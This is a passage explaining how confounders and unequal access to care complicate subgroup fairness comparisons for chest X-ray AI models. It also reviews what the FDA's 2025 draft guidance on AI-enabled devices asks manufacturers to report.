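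### Controlling away the effects of unequal care

Holding severity constant can hide the effects of late referral, as described earlier, and holding age or prevalence constant can cause the same problem. Pfohl and colleagues point out that racial and ethnic groups differ in their exposure to social conditions that damage health, which changes the patients and diseases in the data.

Suppose 60% of the patients with an abnormality are young in Group B and 20% in Group A. Group B lives in a young neighbourhood, which by itself would make 40% of these patients young. The rest of the difference arises because poor housing and late treatment make people in Group B ill at an earlier age. With the same error rates as before, the gap splits as follows:

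| Share of young patients | FPR | What accounts for the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Group A) | 0.18 | |
| 40% (Group B with equal living conditions and care) | 0.21 | A younger neighbourhood |
| 60% (Group B as it is) | 0.24 | Earlier illness |

Balancing on age removes all six points, including the three that result from disadvantage. To remove only the other three, the evaluator would need to know the 40% figure. No hospital dataset contains it, because it is what would be observed if the two groups had equal living conditions and care. Studies of how early a disease begins in different populations could support an estimate, but the figure would still be an assumption.

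A further problem is that prevalence and severity depend on who gets an X-ray. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that patients of low socioeconomic status may have fewer interactions with the healthcare system. If 100 people in each group have an effusion, and doctors X-ray 90 of them in Group A but only 60 in Group B, a model with a TPR of 0.80 finds 72 effusions in Group A and 48 in Group B. The TPR will be 0.80 in both groups in every test set made from these X-rays, balanced or not. The model didn't cause the difference in effusions found, but a hospital that wants equal care needs to know about it and can learn of it only from data about people who were never X-rayed.

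The earlier advice to report results with and without controlling for severity also applies to other characteristics. The evaluator can add controls one at a time and publish the gap at each step, starting with the raw gap, then the gap among patients of the same age, then the gap among patients of the same age and severity. Readers who think that severity results from unequal care can use the gap that controls only for age. Older patients are often sicker, so how much of the gap each control appears to explain depends on the order in which the controls are added. The evaluator should therefore choose the order in advance.

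### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a comparison between groups:

1. Each group's TPR and FPR on the original and balanced test sets, with the threshold and how the evaluator chose it.
2. The target distribution and the reason for choosing it.
3. The number of patients, the number of images and the error rates in every stratum of every group.
4. A confidence interval for each gap that accounts for weights and repeated patients, along with the smallest gap that the data could reliably detect.
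5. The source of the labels, and their error rate in each group if experts checked a sample.
6. The characteristics that the evaluator did not hold constant, including any left out on purpose because they may result from unequal care.

For the "no finding" comparison in Boston, the last item would include sex, severity, the mix of diseases, the X-ray view and the accuracy of the reports in each racial group. A reader who saw that list next to the balanced FPRs could tell that the result shows only that the model treats White and Black patients of similar age nearly alike when judged against the hospital's records.

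### What the FDA's draft guidance asks for

In the United States, manufacturers of AI-based medical devices submit their test results to the Food and Drug Administration. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that they plan their subgroup analyses in advance. The subgroups should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, hospital, equipment and other confounding factors that may affect performance. If demographic data are missing, manufacturers should explain why the data are missing and how they have controlled the resulting risk.

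In the draft, the FDA also asks manufacturers for much of the information needed to judge a test set's composition, including how the data are distributed by severity, disease subtype, other illnesses, demographics and equipment. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. One reason it gives is that when a confounder is present in both the training and the test data, it is hard to notice that a model is right for the wrong reasons. For example, all the diseased cases in a set of melanoma photographs might include a ruler.

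Its recommendations on labels address several of the problems described above. The FDA recommends that manufacturers explain how they established the reference standard (the best available evidence of each patient's true condition) and how uncertain it is. If doctors supplied it, the FDA also asks how many there were, what their qualifications were, what information they saw and how much they disagreed. These recommendations don't specifically include reporting label error rates for each subgroup, which an evaluator would need to detect the kind of error in the first example.

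The list of subgroups has a similar weakness. It includes confounders as further groups to analyse, not as characteristics to hold constant when comparing other groups. If a manufacturer published one table of results by race and another by age, readers could not tell whether age explains a racial gap. A single table of results by race, age and disease together would let them standardise the results.

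The draft requires a sample large enough for a reliable statistical test only when the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup. Otherwise it calls for "reasonable numbers" of patients, so that the results are meaningful. With 100 healthy patients in a subgroup, an FPR of 0.20 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A sample of that size can reveal a serious failure but is far too small to detect a gap of three points. The rule is understandable, since requiring enough patients for every combination of race, sex and age would make many studies unaffordable. But a submission that follows it may be unable to show whether small gaps exist.

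The guidance is not binding and was still a draft in October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on its B-list, for documents the agency publishes if resources permit. FDA made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.
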